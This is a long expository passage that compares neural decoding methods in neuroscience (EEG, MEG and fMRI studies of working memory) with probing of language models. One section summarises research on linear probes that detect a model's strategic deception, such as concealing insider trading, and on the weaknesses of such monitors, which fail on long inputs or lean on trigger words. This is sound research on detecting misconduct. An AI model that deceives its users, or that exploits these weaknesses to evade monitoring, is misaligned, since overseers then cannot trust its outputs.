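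$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_n^2 & \sigma_n^2 \\ \sigma_n^2 & \sigma_n^2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_s^2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The output has variance $\sigma_s^2$, so the pattern is $(1, 0)$, which correctly places the signal in the first channel only.

For EEG and MEG, the pattern is like a column of the lead field, so researchers still need source imaging to estimate where in the head the signal arose. The pattern also doesn't show that the signal is a memory, because if the decoder relies on something else that varies with the label, the correction will accurately map that instead.

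### Eye movements can carry the label

Mostert, Albers and colleagues (2018), in *Eye Movement-Related Confounds in Neural Decoding of Visual Working Memory Representations*, found this problem in their own data. They recorded MEG from 24 volunteers who saw a grating in one of three orientations and then, over an eight-second delay, either kept it in mind or mentally rotated it by 60, 120 or 180 degrees. A decoder trained on the MEG data identified the remembered grating throughout the delay with about 37% accuracy, where chance was 33%. When people rotated the image, the probability the decoder assigned to the original orientation fell, as expected if the decoder's output reflected the image in mind rather than a leftover response to the stimulus.

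Mostert and colleagues then gave the same kind of decoder only the horizontal and vertical position of the eyes, and it produced a similar result. People tended to shift their gaze along the stripes of the grating and hold it there, and when they rotated the image, their gaze partly followed. The average shift was only 0.23 degrees of visual angle. Mostert and colleagues had already tried to remove eye movements from the MEG data with independent component analysis, which splits a recording into statistically independent signals so that researchers can delete the unwanted ones, but traces evidently remained. The corrected activation pattern pointed to sources in visual cortex and at the front of the brain. The frontal sources could have been the eyes, and the visual ones could have been a response to the shifted image.

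The gaze decoder's sustained success fell just short of statistical significance ($p = 0.069$), so the experiment doesn't prove that eye movements explain the entire MEG result. But the rotation condition can't rule out eye movements as an explanation, because gaze also changed with the mental image.

To address this, Mostert and colleagues trained a new decoder on separate blocks in which people watched for a flicker at the centre of the screen while gratings appeared around it. Gaze in these blocks carried no detectable information about orientation. In the memory task, this decoder could read the orientation for a little over a second, but not throughout the delay. It gives a safer estimate of the visual signal, though it could miss a memory that the brain stores in a different form from a seen grating.

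Bae and Luck also checked for eye movements by repeating their analysis without any trial in which the eyes might have moved too far. This removed about a quarter of the data in the second experiment, but they could still decode the orientation from sustained voltages.

### Why orientation can be decoded from fMRI at all

*Framing orientation selectivity* (de Lange and Ekman, 2018) explains that neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, sit in columns that respond to the same orientation. *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1* gives the width of a column as 0.7 to 0.8 mm, while a typical voxel is about 2 mm on each side. A voxel therefore covers columns for many different orientations, and its response should be nearly the same for all of them. Yet decoders can distinguish orientations using V1 voxel responses.

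Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, give three possible explanations for how a decoder can read orientation from V1 voxels. Orientation columns are arranged irregularly, so each voxel might contain slightly more columns for some orientations than for others, and a decoder could combine these small biases across many voxels. Alternatively, V1 might have a coarse map in which a voxel's preferred orientation depends on the part of the visual field it covers. Or the decoder might be reading the response to the edges of the stimulus.

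Roth, Heeger and Merriam (2018), in *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex*, tested the role of edges. Where the stripes of a grating meet the border of its window, the image gains contrast at other orientations and spacings, by an amount that depends on the angle between the stripes and the border. They fed gratings in a ring-shaped window to a computer model of V1 and, at each location, summed the responses of neurons tuned to every orientation. The simulated voxels still responded most to stripes pointing towards the centre of gaze, even though the summing should have removed any preference for orientation.

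The model also predicted that the voxels' preferred orientations would turn by 90 degrees if an overlaid pattern varied the grating's contrast around the circle instead of outwards from the centre. Roth and colleagues tested this in people, and the fMRI recordings showed the shift. A decoder trained with one overlay and tested with the other scored below chance, meaning its answers were systematically wrong. Once the researchers shifted the labels by 90 degrees, it performed almost as well as one trained and tested with the same overlay.

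So edges can determine what an orientation decoder reads, though Roth and colleagues say they can't rule out other sources of orientation information. *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1* supports a coarse map with responses to natural scenes instead of gratings. All three explanations can be true, with the contribution of each depending on the stimulus.

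During the delay in a memory task, the screen shows no grating and so no edges, but if people stored a copy of the image, they might also store the effects of its edges. *Visual working memories are abstractions of percepts* used overlays like those of Roth and colleagues and found that they did not bias brain patterns during memory the way they did during perception. The memory patterns resembled a single line at the remembered orientation. Decoders such as Harrison and Tong's therefore probably don't just read stimulus edges, but they don't seem to read a stored picture of the grating either. Attention spread along the stripes might produce a similar line.

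Decoding accuracy is also a poor guide to which brain region mainly processes a feature. Ritchie and colleagues note that decoders read the direction of motion better from V1 than from MT+, even though most neurons in MT+ respond to direction and fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

Language model researchers can collect millions of labelled activations, so they can train far more powerful decoders than neuroscientists can. But a powerful decoder may learn to compute the label itself instead of finding it in the activation.

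Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. Suppose a probe predicts the part of speech of each word from its activation. For the control task, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always be tag 17. The language model can't have learned these tags. A probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its tag, and testing on new text doesn't prevent this because common words keep recurring. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

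$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe and a small neural network both correctly identified the part of speech of about 97% of words from the activations of ELMo, an earlier language model. Selectivity, the drop in accuracy when the tags were random, was about 26 percentage points for the linear probe and under 5 for the network. The network could learn random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97% accuracy was weak evidence of how ELMo represented parts of speech.

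Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue against preferring weak probes, because the most accurate probe available gives the best estimate of how much information an activation contains. They also note that an activation can't contain more information about a label than the sentence it was computed from does. A language model's contribution must therefore be to make that information easier to extract, but a probe's final accuracy doesn't measure how easy it is to extract.

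Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease by the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels without a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. Both sides train the same probe on those labels and use its predictions to encode the next block, then retrain and continue. The total over $S$ blocks is

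$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}})$$

where $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probability that the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels assigns to the next block. A label costs few bits if the probe expected it.

Suppose there are four labels, so each takes 2 bits to encode without a probe. For one set of activations, a probe learns after 100 examples to give the correct label a probability of 0.97, which reduces the encoding to 0.044 bits per label. For another, the probe gives all four labels equal probability until it has seen 10,000 examples, then reaches 0.97. The final accuracy is the same, but encoding the first 10,000 labels takes about 635 bits in the first case and 20,000 in the second. Voita and Titov found that description length distinguished real tasks from control tasks even where accuracy hardly did, and that it depended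 less than accuracy on the probe's design.

### Othello and the choice of labels

A probe can also fail because the experimenter chose the wrong labels. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained only on lists of moves to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, they tested whether its activations contained the state of each square: black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong. A nonlinear probe, a small neural network, got only 1.7% wrong, compared with 26% on an untrained copy of the model. The activations seemed to encode the board, but in a form that a linear probe couldn't decode.

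Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of as black or white. A linear probe then decoded the board with about 99% accuracy in the later layers.

The difference comes from the players taking turns. Let $m = +1$ if a disc belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t = +1$ if black is about to move and $-1$ if white is. The disc is black when $mt = +1$ and white when $mt = -1$. Suppose the model stores $m$ and $t$ along two separate directions. Black discs then lie at $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, and white discs at $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. No straight line separates the two colours. If all four cases are equally common, both colours average to $(0, 0)$, so linear discriminant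 analysis gives a weight vector of zero. A nonlinear probe can multiply $m$ by $t$ to find the colour, but the probe is then doing part of the computation.

A failed linear probe therefore shows that the chosen labels aren't linearly readable, but the model may still have the information. Nanda and colleagues also changed the activations along the directions they found, and the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. This is better evidence that the model uses "mine" and "yours" than the probe's accuracy alone.

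### Probes on changed data

Ordinary cross-validation tests a decoder on new examples of the same kind it was trained on. Bae and Luck's quadrant test was harder because it held out a whole region of the screen. Probes need similar tests if researchers want to use them on kinds of data they weren't trained on.

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the more encouraging results. The researchers trained a probe on simple examples in which Llama 3.3 70B was told to be honest or dishonest, then tested it on more realistic cases, such as the model concealing insider trading. The probe ranked a deceptive response above an honest one with a probability between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive ones. The researchers still judged this insufficient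 for a robust defence.

Probes for malicious requests have done worse. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that these probes performed poorly on unfamiliar datasets. On familiar data, simple classifiers based on short word sequences did about as well, which suggests that the probes didn't need to detect harmfulness. Wang and colleagues traced much of the probes' success to trigger words and the phrasing of instructions. As in the eye-movement problem, incidental features of the examples predicted the label.

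Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that probes trained on sparse autoencoder features had no consistent advantage over ordinary probes when data were scarce, when labels were unbalanced or wrong, or when the test data differed from the training data.

A long input can be enough to make a probe fail. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* that probes trained on short inputs had trouble with long ones. One possible cause is averaging the probe's scores across tokens. If 50 tokens each score 1 and all others score 0, the average is 0.5 for an input of 100 tokens but 0.005 for one of 10,000. Taking the highest score instead avoids this dilution, but a longer input also gives more chances for a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues got better results with probes designed for long inputs, but the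 probes also needed varied training data to hold up under other changes, such as conversations with several turns.

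## Following remembered contents over time

If one decoder can read a remembered orientation early in a delay and another can read it two seconds later, the brain may have held the orientation in one lasting pattern of activity or in a series of different ones. Researchers distinguish these possibilities by training a decoder at one moment and testing it at another, a method called temporal generalization.

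### Stable and changing codes

Researchers train a separate decoder on the recordings from each moment of a trial, then test each decoder on held-out trials at every moment. The accuracies form a matrix with one row per training time and one column per testing time. The diagonal shows how accurate each decoder is at the moment it was trained on.

Take the remembered grating again, tilted right ($y = +1$) or left ($y = -1$), and suppose the recording at time $t$ is

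$$x_t = y\,p_t + \text{noise}$$

where $p_t$ is the pattern across channels that carries the tilt at that moment. Let each pattern have length one, and let the noise be normally distributed and independent across channels, with a standard deviation of one. A decoder trained at time $t$ then has weights proportional to $p_t$, and its accuracy at time $t'$ is $\Phi(p_t \cdot p_{t'})$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

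If the pattern never changes, the product is always 1 and accuracy is 84% everywhere. If three moments have three perpendicular patterns, the product is 0 off the diagonal and accuracy there is 50%, which is chance:

$$\text{stable} = \begin{pmatrix} 84 & 84 & 84 \\ 84 & 84 & 84 \\ 84 & 84 & 84 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{changing} = \begin{pmatrix} 84 & 50 & 50 \\ 50 & 84 & 50 \\ 50 & 50 & 84 \end{pmatrix}$$

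Real matrices often fall in between. If the second pattern lies halfway between the first and the third, at 45 degrees to each, a decoder trained at the first moment is 84% accurate at that moment, 76% at the second and 50% at the third. Over many moments, this kind of gradual change produces a thick diagonal.

An off-diagonal entry can also be low because the signal has faded. If the third pattern were just the first pattern at one-fifth strength, a decoder trained at the first moment would be only 58% accurate at the third, but so would a decoder trained at the third. *Dynamic hidden states underlying working-memory-guided behavior* (Wolff, Jochim and colleagues, 2017) therefore counts a code as changing only where the off-diagonal entry is lower than the diagonal entries for both moments. Even then, the matrix doesn't show whether one group of neurons changed its code or the activity moved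 to another part of the brain.

Trübutschek, Marti and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity*, applied temporal generalization to MEG recordings of a memory delay. A square flashed in one of 20 positions, followed by a mask that often kept participants from noticing it. After 2.5 to 4 seconds, they reported its position and rated how clearly they had seen it. They chose the exact position on 69% of the trials where they reported seeing the square and 22% of those where they reported not seeing it, compared with 5% expected by chance.

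Decoders trained to tell seen from unseen trials worked mainly near the times they were trained on, producing a thick diagonal. A decoder trained on the period from 300 to 600 milliseconds after the square still worked weakly at about 700 milliseconds, but this result didn't survive correction for multiple comparisons. The brain activity that distinguished seen from unseen trials therefore kept changing. However, these decoders detected whether a person had noticed the square, not where it was.

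Trübutschek and colleagues could also decode the square's position when people had seen it. On unseen trials that signal vanished, although people still did better than chance. One explanation is that they had seen the square on some of these trials and gave the wrong rating. This would account for the 22% only if people had misrated about 27% of the "unseen" trials and performed as well on them as on seen trials. People might also have guessed the position at once and consciously remembered the guess. In either case, some unseen trials should resemble seen ones in the MEG data, but Trübutschek and colleagues argue that they did not. They propose that the brain can keep a memory for several seconds without sustained activity.

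### Memory without ongoing activity

According to this proposal, neurons that fire when an item arrives briefly change the strength of their connections. *Maintenance of color memoranda in activity-quiescent working memory states* (Kandemir, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2024) gives the likely cause as raised levels of calcium and neurotransmitter after firing. The altered connections can then keep the memory after the firing stops, and neuroscientists call a memory held this way "activity-silent".

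A simplified network shows how the brain could recover such a memory:

$$r = (W + \Delta W_m)\,u$$

Here $u$ is the input to the network, $r$ is its response, $W$ contains the usual connection strengths and $\Delta W_m$ is the temporary change left by memory $m$. Without an input, the response is zero for every memory, but with one it depends on $m$, even if the input is the same on every trial. EEG and MEG measure activity rather than connection strengths, so there would be nothing to decode from them during a silent delay.

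The proposal could also explain how people remember several items while attending to one. *Neural mechanisms of attending to items in working memory* describes a model network in which sustained activity represents only one item at a time. A decoder can read the attended item from the network's activity, but not the others until an untargeted pulse of stimulation makes them readable again.

### The flash experiments

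If the proposal is right, the brain's response to a flash unrelated to the memory should still depend on what the person remembers. Wolff, Ding and colleagues (2015) tested this with 24 people in *Revealing hidden states in visual working memory using electroencephalography*. They compared the method to sonar, in which the echo of a known pulse reveals an unseen shape. Each person remembered the orientation of a faint grating. About 1.2 seconds later, a high-contrast bull's-eye, which they had been told to ignore, appeared on half the trials, and the memory test came on the other half.

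The decoder used 17 electrodes at the back of the head. It compared each trial with the average of the other trials at similar orientations and with the average at perpendicular orientations, which amounts to linear discriminant analysis. It could read the orientation starting 68 milliseconds after the grating appeared. Its performance had fallen almost to baseline by the time of the flash, but was above chance again from 140 to 408 milliseconds after the flash. On some trials the flash came 60 milliseconds later than on others, and the recovery shifted by about the same amount. That shift would not occur if people were recalling the grating because they expected the test.

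A decoder trained on the response to the grating couldn't decode the response to the flash, and vice versa. So the flash didn't simply bring back the original pattern, which fits the equation above, where the response depends on both the input and the memory. The delay before the flash wasn't fully silent. When Wolff and colleagues included the trials without a flash, decoding stayed above chance to the end of the 1.4-second window. Gaps in above-chance decoding appeared only when they used half as much data.

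The 2017 experiments compared items that people needed first, later or not at all. In the first experiment, 30 people saw two gratings side by side and then a cue showing which one to remember. After the flash, Wolff and colleagues could decode the cued grating but not the one people could forget. In the second, 19 people had to remember both gratings and knew which one would be tested first. Before the flash, the decoder could read the first-tested grating until the end of the 1.2-second window, by which time its code had become more stable, but it could read the other for only about half a second. After the flash, it could read both, although the result for the grating tested later was only just significant ($p = 0.045$).

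People also answered more accurately when the flash gave a clearer reading of the item they needed. In a separate experiment with 20 people, the flash had no detectable effect on memory performance. Wolff and colleagues concluded that ongoing activity follows attention, while hidden states hold the contents of working memory.

### Finding the memory before the flash

*Pinging the brain with visual impulses reveals electrically active, not activity-silent* challenges that conclusion using the same recordings. The original decoder used voltage, but the reanalysis used alpha power and could decode the set-aside grating throughout the delay.

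| Item | Voltage before flash, original analysis | Voltage after flash | Alpha power before flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended | Decodable | Decodable | Decodable |
| Set aside for later | Not decodable | Decodable | Decodable |
| Discarded | Not decodable | Not decodable | Not decodable |

Voltage and power can give different results because of the timing of oscillations. Suppose an oscillation is stronger for one orientation than another but begins at a random point in its cycle on each trial. At any instant the voltage is as likely to be positive as negative, so it averages to zero across trials for both orientations, even though the power differs.

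The reanalysis also found signs of the set-aside grating in the voltage. Pooling all trials over the 200 milliseconds before the flash gave a result just short of significance ($p = 0.06$). In the sessions where decoding had worked best early in the delay, the decoder could read the grating throughout the delay ($p = 0.002$) and immediately before the flash ($p = 0.039$). Discarded gratings stayed at chance in the same kind of analysis, which suggests that choosing good sessions does not by itself explain the result.

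In *Correction*, Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte (2022) withdrew their reanalysis's claim that the flash revived the set-aside memory only in the sessions with a sustained code. To measure the effect of the flash, they had subtracted the average voltage just before it, a common way to remove slow drift. That period contained traces of the memory, so the subtraction introduced a false signal.

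This problem also affects the interpretation of the 2017 flash effect. Suppose the memory pattern is $m$ before the flash and the flash wipes it out. Subtracting the pre-flash baseline leaves $m - m = 0$ before the flash and $0 - m = -m$ afterwards. A decoder trained after the flash can read $-m$ as easily as $m$, so it looks as if the flash revived the memory. In the reanalysis, the increase in the 2017 data isn't visible without this subtraction. The 2015 experiment is less vulnerable because its baseline came from before the grating appeared.

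A flash might also improve decoding without reviving a memory, by making the EEG less variable from trial to trial. In the earlier example, halving the noise would raise accuracy from 84% to 98% with the memory pattern unchanged. The flashes did reduce variability, and in the 2015 data, trials with better decoding were less variable. A second explanation in the reanalysis is that the flash briefly strengthens a memory that the network is already maintaining through activity. By contrast, a simulation of synaptic memory predicted that variability would rise.

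EEG variability did rise after transcranial magnetic stimulation, which uses magnetic pulses to excite neurons through the skull. These pulses also change memory performance, so responses to them may be better evidence for silent storage than responses to flashes. However, small differences in where researchers held the coil could also have increased the variability.

### Replies and later results

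Part of the dispute was about what alpha power means. Bae and Luck had found that it tracked an attended location but not a remembered orientation, so the alpha signal for the set-aside grating might reflect attention to space. In *What is the functional role of delay-related alpha oscillations during working memory?*, Wolff, Akyurek and Stokes (2021) restated their view that a flash can reveal unattended memories that otherwise show no persistent activity. *Sustained alpha oscillations serve attentional prioritization in working memory, not maintenance* gives its conclusion in its title. If that conclusion is right, the set-aside gratings were still getting some attention, so the delay in the 2017 experiment would not have been silent, although synapses could have been storing the gratings at the same time.

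Kandemir and colleagues avoided spatial cues by using colours. Thirty people saw two coloured discs in turn at the centre of the screen, then a cue to remember one. The researchers could decode the cued colour from alpha power until the flash, but soon could no longer decode the uncued one. After the flash, they could decode both colours from voltage. This supports a hidden trace more strongly than the 2017 result does, because the researchers had also looked for the uncued colour in alpha power before the flash. But before the flash, they could not decode even the cued colour from voltage, although they could decode it from alpha power. Decoding from alpha power could likewise have missed the uncued colour.

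In *Neural mechanisms of learned suppression uncovered by probing the hidden attentional priority map*, Huang, van Moorselaar and colleagues (2025) used two measures of alpha activity to track a location that 24 people were remembering. Alpha activity with the same timing across trials soon stopped carrying information about the location, but a neutral display later restored it. Total alpha power, which also includes oscillations with varying timing, carried this information throughout. A researcher using only the first measure could easily have reported a silent memory.

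Flashes during recall did not reliably improve the decoding of remembered images in van Bree, Mackenzie and Wimber (2024), *No evidence that visual impulses enhance the readout of retrieved long-term memory*. The 29 people analysed had learned pairs of verbs and images, and later recalled each image from its verb. This doesn't contradict the working memory results, since people had to retrieve the images from long-term memory, and the moment of recall probably varied from trial to trial.

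*Behaviorally Irrelevant Feature Matching Increases Neural and Behavioral Working Memory Readout* reports that matching a feature irrelevant to the task improves the readout of a memory. If so, flashes probably do more than reduce noise across the whole EEG. But a flash could interact with the memory network whether it stores its contents in activity or in synapses, so this result can't settle the dispute either. Flashes have helped researchers decode working memory in several experiments, but those experiments haven't established that the memories were silent beforehand.

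### A reversed code for items set aside

Even when a set-aside item remains in ongoing activity, its pattern may change. In *Tracking stimulus representation across a 2-back visual working memory task*, Wan, Cai and colleagues (2020) followed gratings through a task in which people compare each grating with the one two places earlier. After comparing a new grating, people have to set it aside while they use the one before it, then return to it for the next comparison.

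Wan and colleagues recorded EEG from 30 people. They used a separate task, with only one grating to remember, to fit an inverted encoding model, which estimates a grating's orientation from the EEG based on how orientation affects the signal. They then applied the model to the 2-back task. When people set a grating aside, the estimate took an opposite form, and when they needed the grating again, the original form returned. For orientations, "opposite" can mean a shift of 90 degrees, so a grating at 30 degrees would look like one at 120.

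In the earlier notation, the pattern changes from $p$ to $-p$ and back. If the item is in use at the first and third moments and set aside at the second, the matrix becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 84 & 16 & 84 \\ 16 & 84 & 16 \\ 84 & 16 & 84 \end{pmatrix}$$

With chance at 50%, an accuracy of 16% is as far from chance as 84%, so a decoder trained on the attended item systematically misclassifies the set-aside item. A researcher who tests only for accuracy above 50% would miss this pattern.

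A pilot study with 12 people had found the same reversal, but its successive gratings always differed by at least a minimum angle. An estimate that tracked only the attended grating would therefore have tended to point away from the set-aside one, even if the recording contained no information about it. Wan and colleagues removed this minimum for the main experiment and specified their hypotheses in advance. They also added a 1-back task, in which people never set the current grating aside, to check whether the pattern reverses just because time passes. Two earlier fMRI studies, by van Loon and colleagues and by Yu, Teng and Postle, had found similar reversals, so the effect doesn't depend on a single method.

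Reversal can also make a memory seem to disappear. If the pattern reverses at slightly different times on different trials, there may be a moment when half the trials contain $p$ and half contain $-p$. The average across trials is then zero, and a linear decoder trained at that moment cannot detect the memory, although every trial contains it at full strength.

### When decoding fails

A failed decoding shows only that one kind of decoder could not detect a content in one kind of recording with the available trials, so the content may still be present. The result can also depend on the brain region. Wan and colleagues describe an fMRI study by Christophel and colleagues in which only the attended item could be decoded from early visual areas, but the unattended item could still be decoded from parietal and frontal regions.

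The number of trials also limits what a failure can show. Suppose a decoder's true accuracy is 52% and a researcher tests it on 400 trials from one person. The researcher might count the test as a success if accuracy exceeds about 54%, which would happen by chance only one time in 20. The decoder would pass this test only about one time in five.

Failure to decode an item is more convincing evidence that it has left memory when the same analysis succeeds for a comparable item. The 2017 data come close to this standard, since decoding of the discarded gratings stayed at chance in analyses that could detect the set-aside ones. But Kandemir and colleagues could decode the discarded colour after a flash, and people's answers were biased away from it. In *Drifting codes within a stable coding scheme for working memory*, decoding of the uncued grating after a flash just missed significance ($p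 = 0.051$) and didn't differ significantly from decoding of the cued one, so the experiment provides no good evidence that people had cleared the uncued grating from memory.

### Contents stored at earlier tokens

In a transformer, a content can be missing from the current activation and still be available for later use. Suppose a model identifies Texas at the token "Dallas" and several more tokens follow. The activations at those tokens might contain nothing about Texas, so a probe applied to them would fail. Attention can still fetch it at the final token, where its output is the weighted average of the values:

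$$a = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

A large weight $\alpha_j$ on "Dallas" brings information about Texas into the current activation.

This resembles the synaptic proposal mathematically. Leave out the step that turns the scores into weights summing to one, and let each weight be the product of a key $k_j$ and the query $q$. Then

$$a = \sum_j v_j\,(k_j^\top q) = \Big(\sum_j v_j k_j^\top\Big)\, q$$

The matrix in brackets has the same role as $\Delta W_m$. Earlier inputs determine it, and it produces a response only when a query arrives.

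The two systems keep information differently. Synaptic changes fade within seconds, and EEG doesn't record them. A transformer's keys and values stay fixed for as long as the model keeps them, and anyone with access to the model can read them. A probe at "Dallas" could find Texas while probes at later tokens fail, so the content would be silent only at the positions the researcher happened to test. A query is also specific, because training shapes it to retrieve useful information, whereas the flash in Wolff and colleagues' experiments was the same whatever people remembered.

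Researchers can search a transformer much more thoroughly than a brain by testing every position and layer. They need to train separate probes for different layers, because the same content can be encoded differently from one layer to the next. Even a complete search with linear probes can miss information, as it did when researchers probed Othello-GPT for which discs were black and which were white.

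## Linking an internal state to the input that caused it

A decoder trained on 16 orientations can only output one of those 16. But a photograph or story could be any of billions, and researchers can't collect training trials for each. Encoding models instead use features that many inputs share. Once researchers know how each feature affects the recording, they can predict the recording for an input the person has never encountered. They can then check which of several possible inputs gives the prediction closest to the actual recording.

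### Identifying an image from brain activity

Let $x_j(i)$ be the strength of feature $j$ in input $i$. In the simplest encoding model, the predicted response of voxel $v$ is a weighted sum:

$$\hat{s}_v(i) = \sum_j w_{vj}\,x_j(i)$$

Researchers estimate the weights by regression on a set of training inputs. To identify a new input from its recording $s$, they compute the predicted recording for every candidate input and choose the candidate whose prediction correlates best with $s$.

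Kay, Naselaris and colleagues (2008) did this with fMRI in *Identifying natural images from human brain activity*. Two of the authors looked at 1,750 photographs while the scanner recorded from visual areas V1, V2 and V3. The features described an image's contrast at each location, for stripes of each orientation and width. The two then looked at 120 new photographs, and the method correctly identified 92% of them for one person and 72% for the other, where chance was 0.8%.

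Those scores came from averaging 13 viewings of each photograph. With a single viewing, they fell to 51% and 32%. Adding more candidates reduced accuracy less, and the better participant's was still 82% with 1,000 images to choose from. The method also used more than the location of contrast in the image. Kay and colleagues tested a simpler model that kept the location and size of the area each voxel responds to but ignored orientation and stripe width. They extrapolated that its accuracy would drop to 10% with about 126,000 candidates, while the full model's would drop that far only with about 3 billion.

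Identification is easier than it may sound, because the correct photograph is always among the candidates. If the person had looked at any other photograph, the method would still have returned one of the candidates. The features also don't describe what a photograph depicts, so the method could identify a photograph of a dog without any information about whether the person had recognised a dog. Its errors tended to be images that looked similar to the correct one.

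Successful identification also doesn't show that the brain uses the model's features. *Neural encoding with unsupervised spiking convolutional neural network* reports 97% and 91% accuracy on the same task with different features. A model can succeed just because its features correlate with the ones the system uses. For example, a computer that stores the numbers from 0 to 99 in binary doesn't use decimal digits, but the bit that stands for 64 is always on when the tens digit is 7, 8 or 9. An encoding model built on decimal digits would therefore identify the stored number more often than chance.

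*Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* warns that a common way of matching text features to the slow fMRI signal makes slowly varying features correlate with word rate. A brain region that responds only to how fast someone is talking can then appear to track the discourse.

In *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) consider encoding models better than decoders for comparing sets of features, because two sets can be equally easy to decode even when one accounts for far more of the activity. But this comparison favours richer feature sets. A list of every letter in a sentence would almost certainly predict a language model's activations better than a list of grammatical labels, but it would tell us little about how the model represents the sentence.

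### Matching recordings to speech

Researchers can also identify an input by going from the recording to the features and comparing candidates there. Défossez, Caucheteux and colleagues (2022), in *Decoding speech from non-invasive brain recordings*, used this approach on public EEG and MEG recordings of 169 people listening to speech. They took the features from wav2vec 2.0, a neural network trained on 56,000 hours of audio. A second network turned three seconds of brain activity into an array of numbers $Z$ with the same shape as the features $Y_j$ of each three-second audio segment. The probability that segment $j$ was the one the person heard is

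$$p_j = \frac{e^{\langle Z, Y_j \rangle}}{\sum_k e^{\langle Z, Y_k \rangle}}$$

where $\langle Z, Y_j \rangle$ multiplies the two arrays entry by entry and adds up the results. Training minimises $-\log p_j$ for the correct segment, with other segments from the same batch as the alternatives. Because the network learns by contrasting the right segment with wrong ones, this method is known as contrastive learning.

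Défossez and colleagues had first tried to predict the sound directly, but the predictions mostly showed that someone was speaking and differed little between segments. The formula shows why contrastive learning helps. If all segments share a component $c$, so that $Y_j = c + u_j$, the factor $e^{\langle Z, c \rangle}$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and cancels. Predicting $c$ therefore doesn't help the network, so it has to learn how the segments differ.

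With MEG, the network ranked the correct segment first among 1,594 candidates 44% of the time (chance was 0.06%) and in the top ten 72.5% of the time (chance was 0.6%). With EEG, it ranked the correct segment in the top ten of 2,604 candidates 19.1% of the time (chance was 0.4%). The instruments may not explain the whole difference, since this MEG dataset contained 49 hours of recordings and the EEG dataset contained 19. No sentence appeared in both the training and test data, so the network hadn't simply memorised the brain's response to each segment.

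These scores don't show which properties of speech the network detected. To find out, Semenkov, Kleeva and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable MEG Decoding of Perceived Speech*, trained a smaller network of the same general kind after removing signals from the eyes and heart. It chose the right segment out of 1,005 about 40% of the time. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier 44%, because the researchers prepared the recordings and selected the test segments differently. They then replaced the MEG recorded during a particular speech feature, such as a vowel, with MEG from other moments. If replacements recorded without a vowel lower the accuracy more than replacements recorded with one, the network must have been using something that goes with vowels.

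By this test, 15 of 19 features contributed, and the largest effects came from silence, loudness, vowels and the onsets of sounds. These are all properties of the audio that a listener would hear even without understanding the language. Some of the MEG recordings came from people listening to words in random order. Replacing these with recordings from stories improved the matching, which suggests that more than sound might be involved. Meaning could explain the improvement, but people may also pay closer attention to a story, and speakers read stories with a different rhythm from lists.

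### Inverted encoding models and the shape of a curve

Wan and colleagues used an inverted encoding model in their study of gratings that people set aside and later returned to. This method runs the encoding model backwards to produce a curve over all possible orientations, rather than testing candidates one by one. The analyst first imagines a few detectors, each tuned to respond most to one orientation. Neuroscientists call these "channels", though they aren't the recording channels of EEG. *Investigating the Roles of the Visual and Parietal Cortex* uses six such detectors to cover the range of remembered orientations, and the tuning curve of each is the positive half of a sine wave raised to the sixth power.

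The model assumes that every voxel adds up the responses of these detectors:

$$B = CW$$

$B$ contains the recordings, with a row for each trial and a column for each voxel. $C$ contains the responses that the imagined detectors would give on each trial, which the analyst can calculate from the orientations shown. $W$ says how much each detector contributes to each voxel, and regression on the training trials gives

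$$\hat{W} = (C^\top C)^{-1} C^\top B$$

For new recordings $B$, the analyst then holds $\hat{W}$ fixed and solves for the detector responses:

$$\hat{C} = B\hat{W}^\top(\hat{W}\hat{W}^\top)^{-1}$$

Plotting each row of $\hat{C}$ against the detectors' preferred orientations normally gives a curve that peaks near the orientation the person saw or remembered. The curve looks a lot like a neuron's tuning curve, and researchers have interpreted its height and width as properties of the brain's representation. *The cognitive neuroscience of visual short-term memory* (Postle, 2015) describes a study in which people with sharper curves in V1 and part of V2 recalled orientations more precisely.

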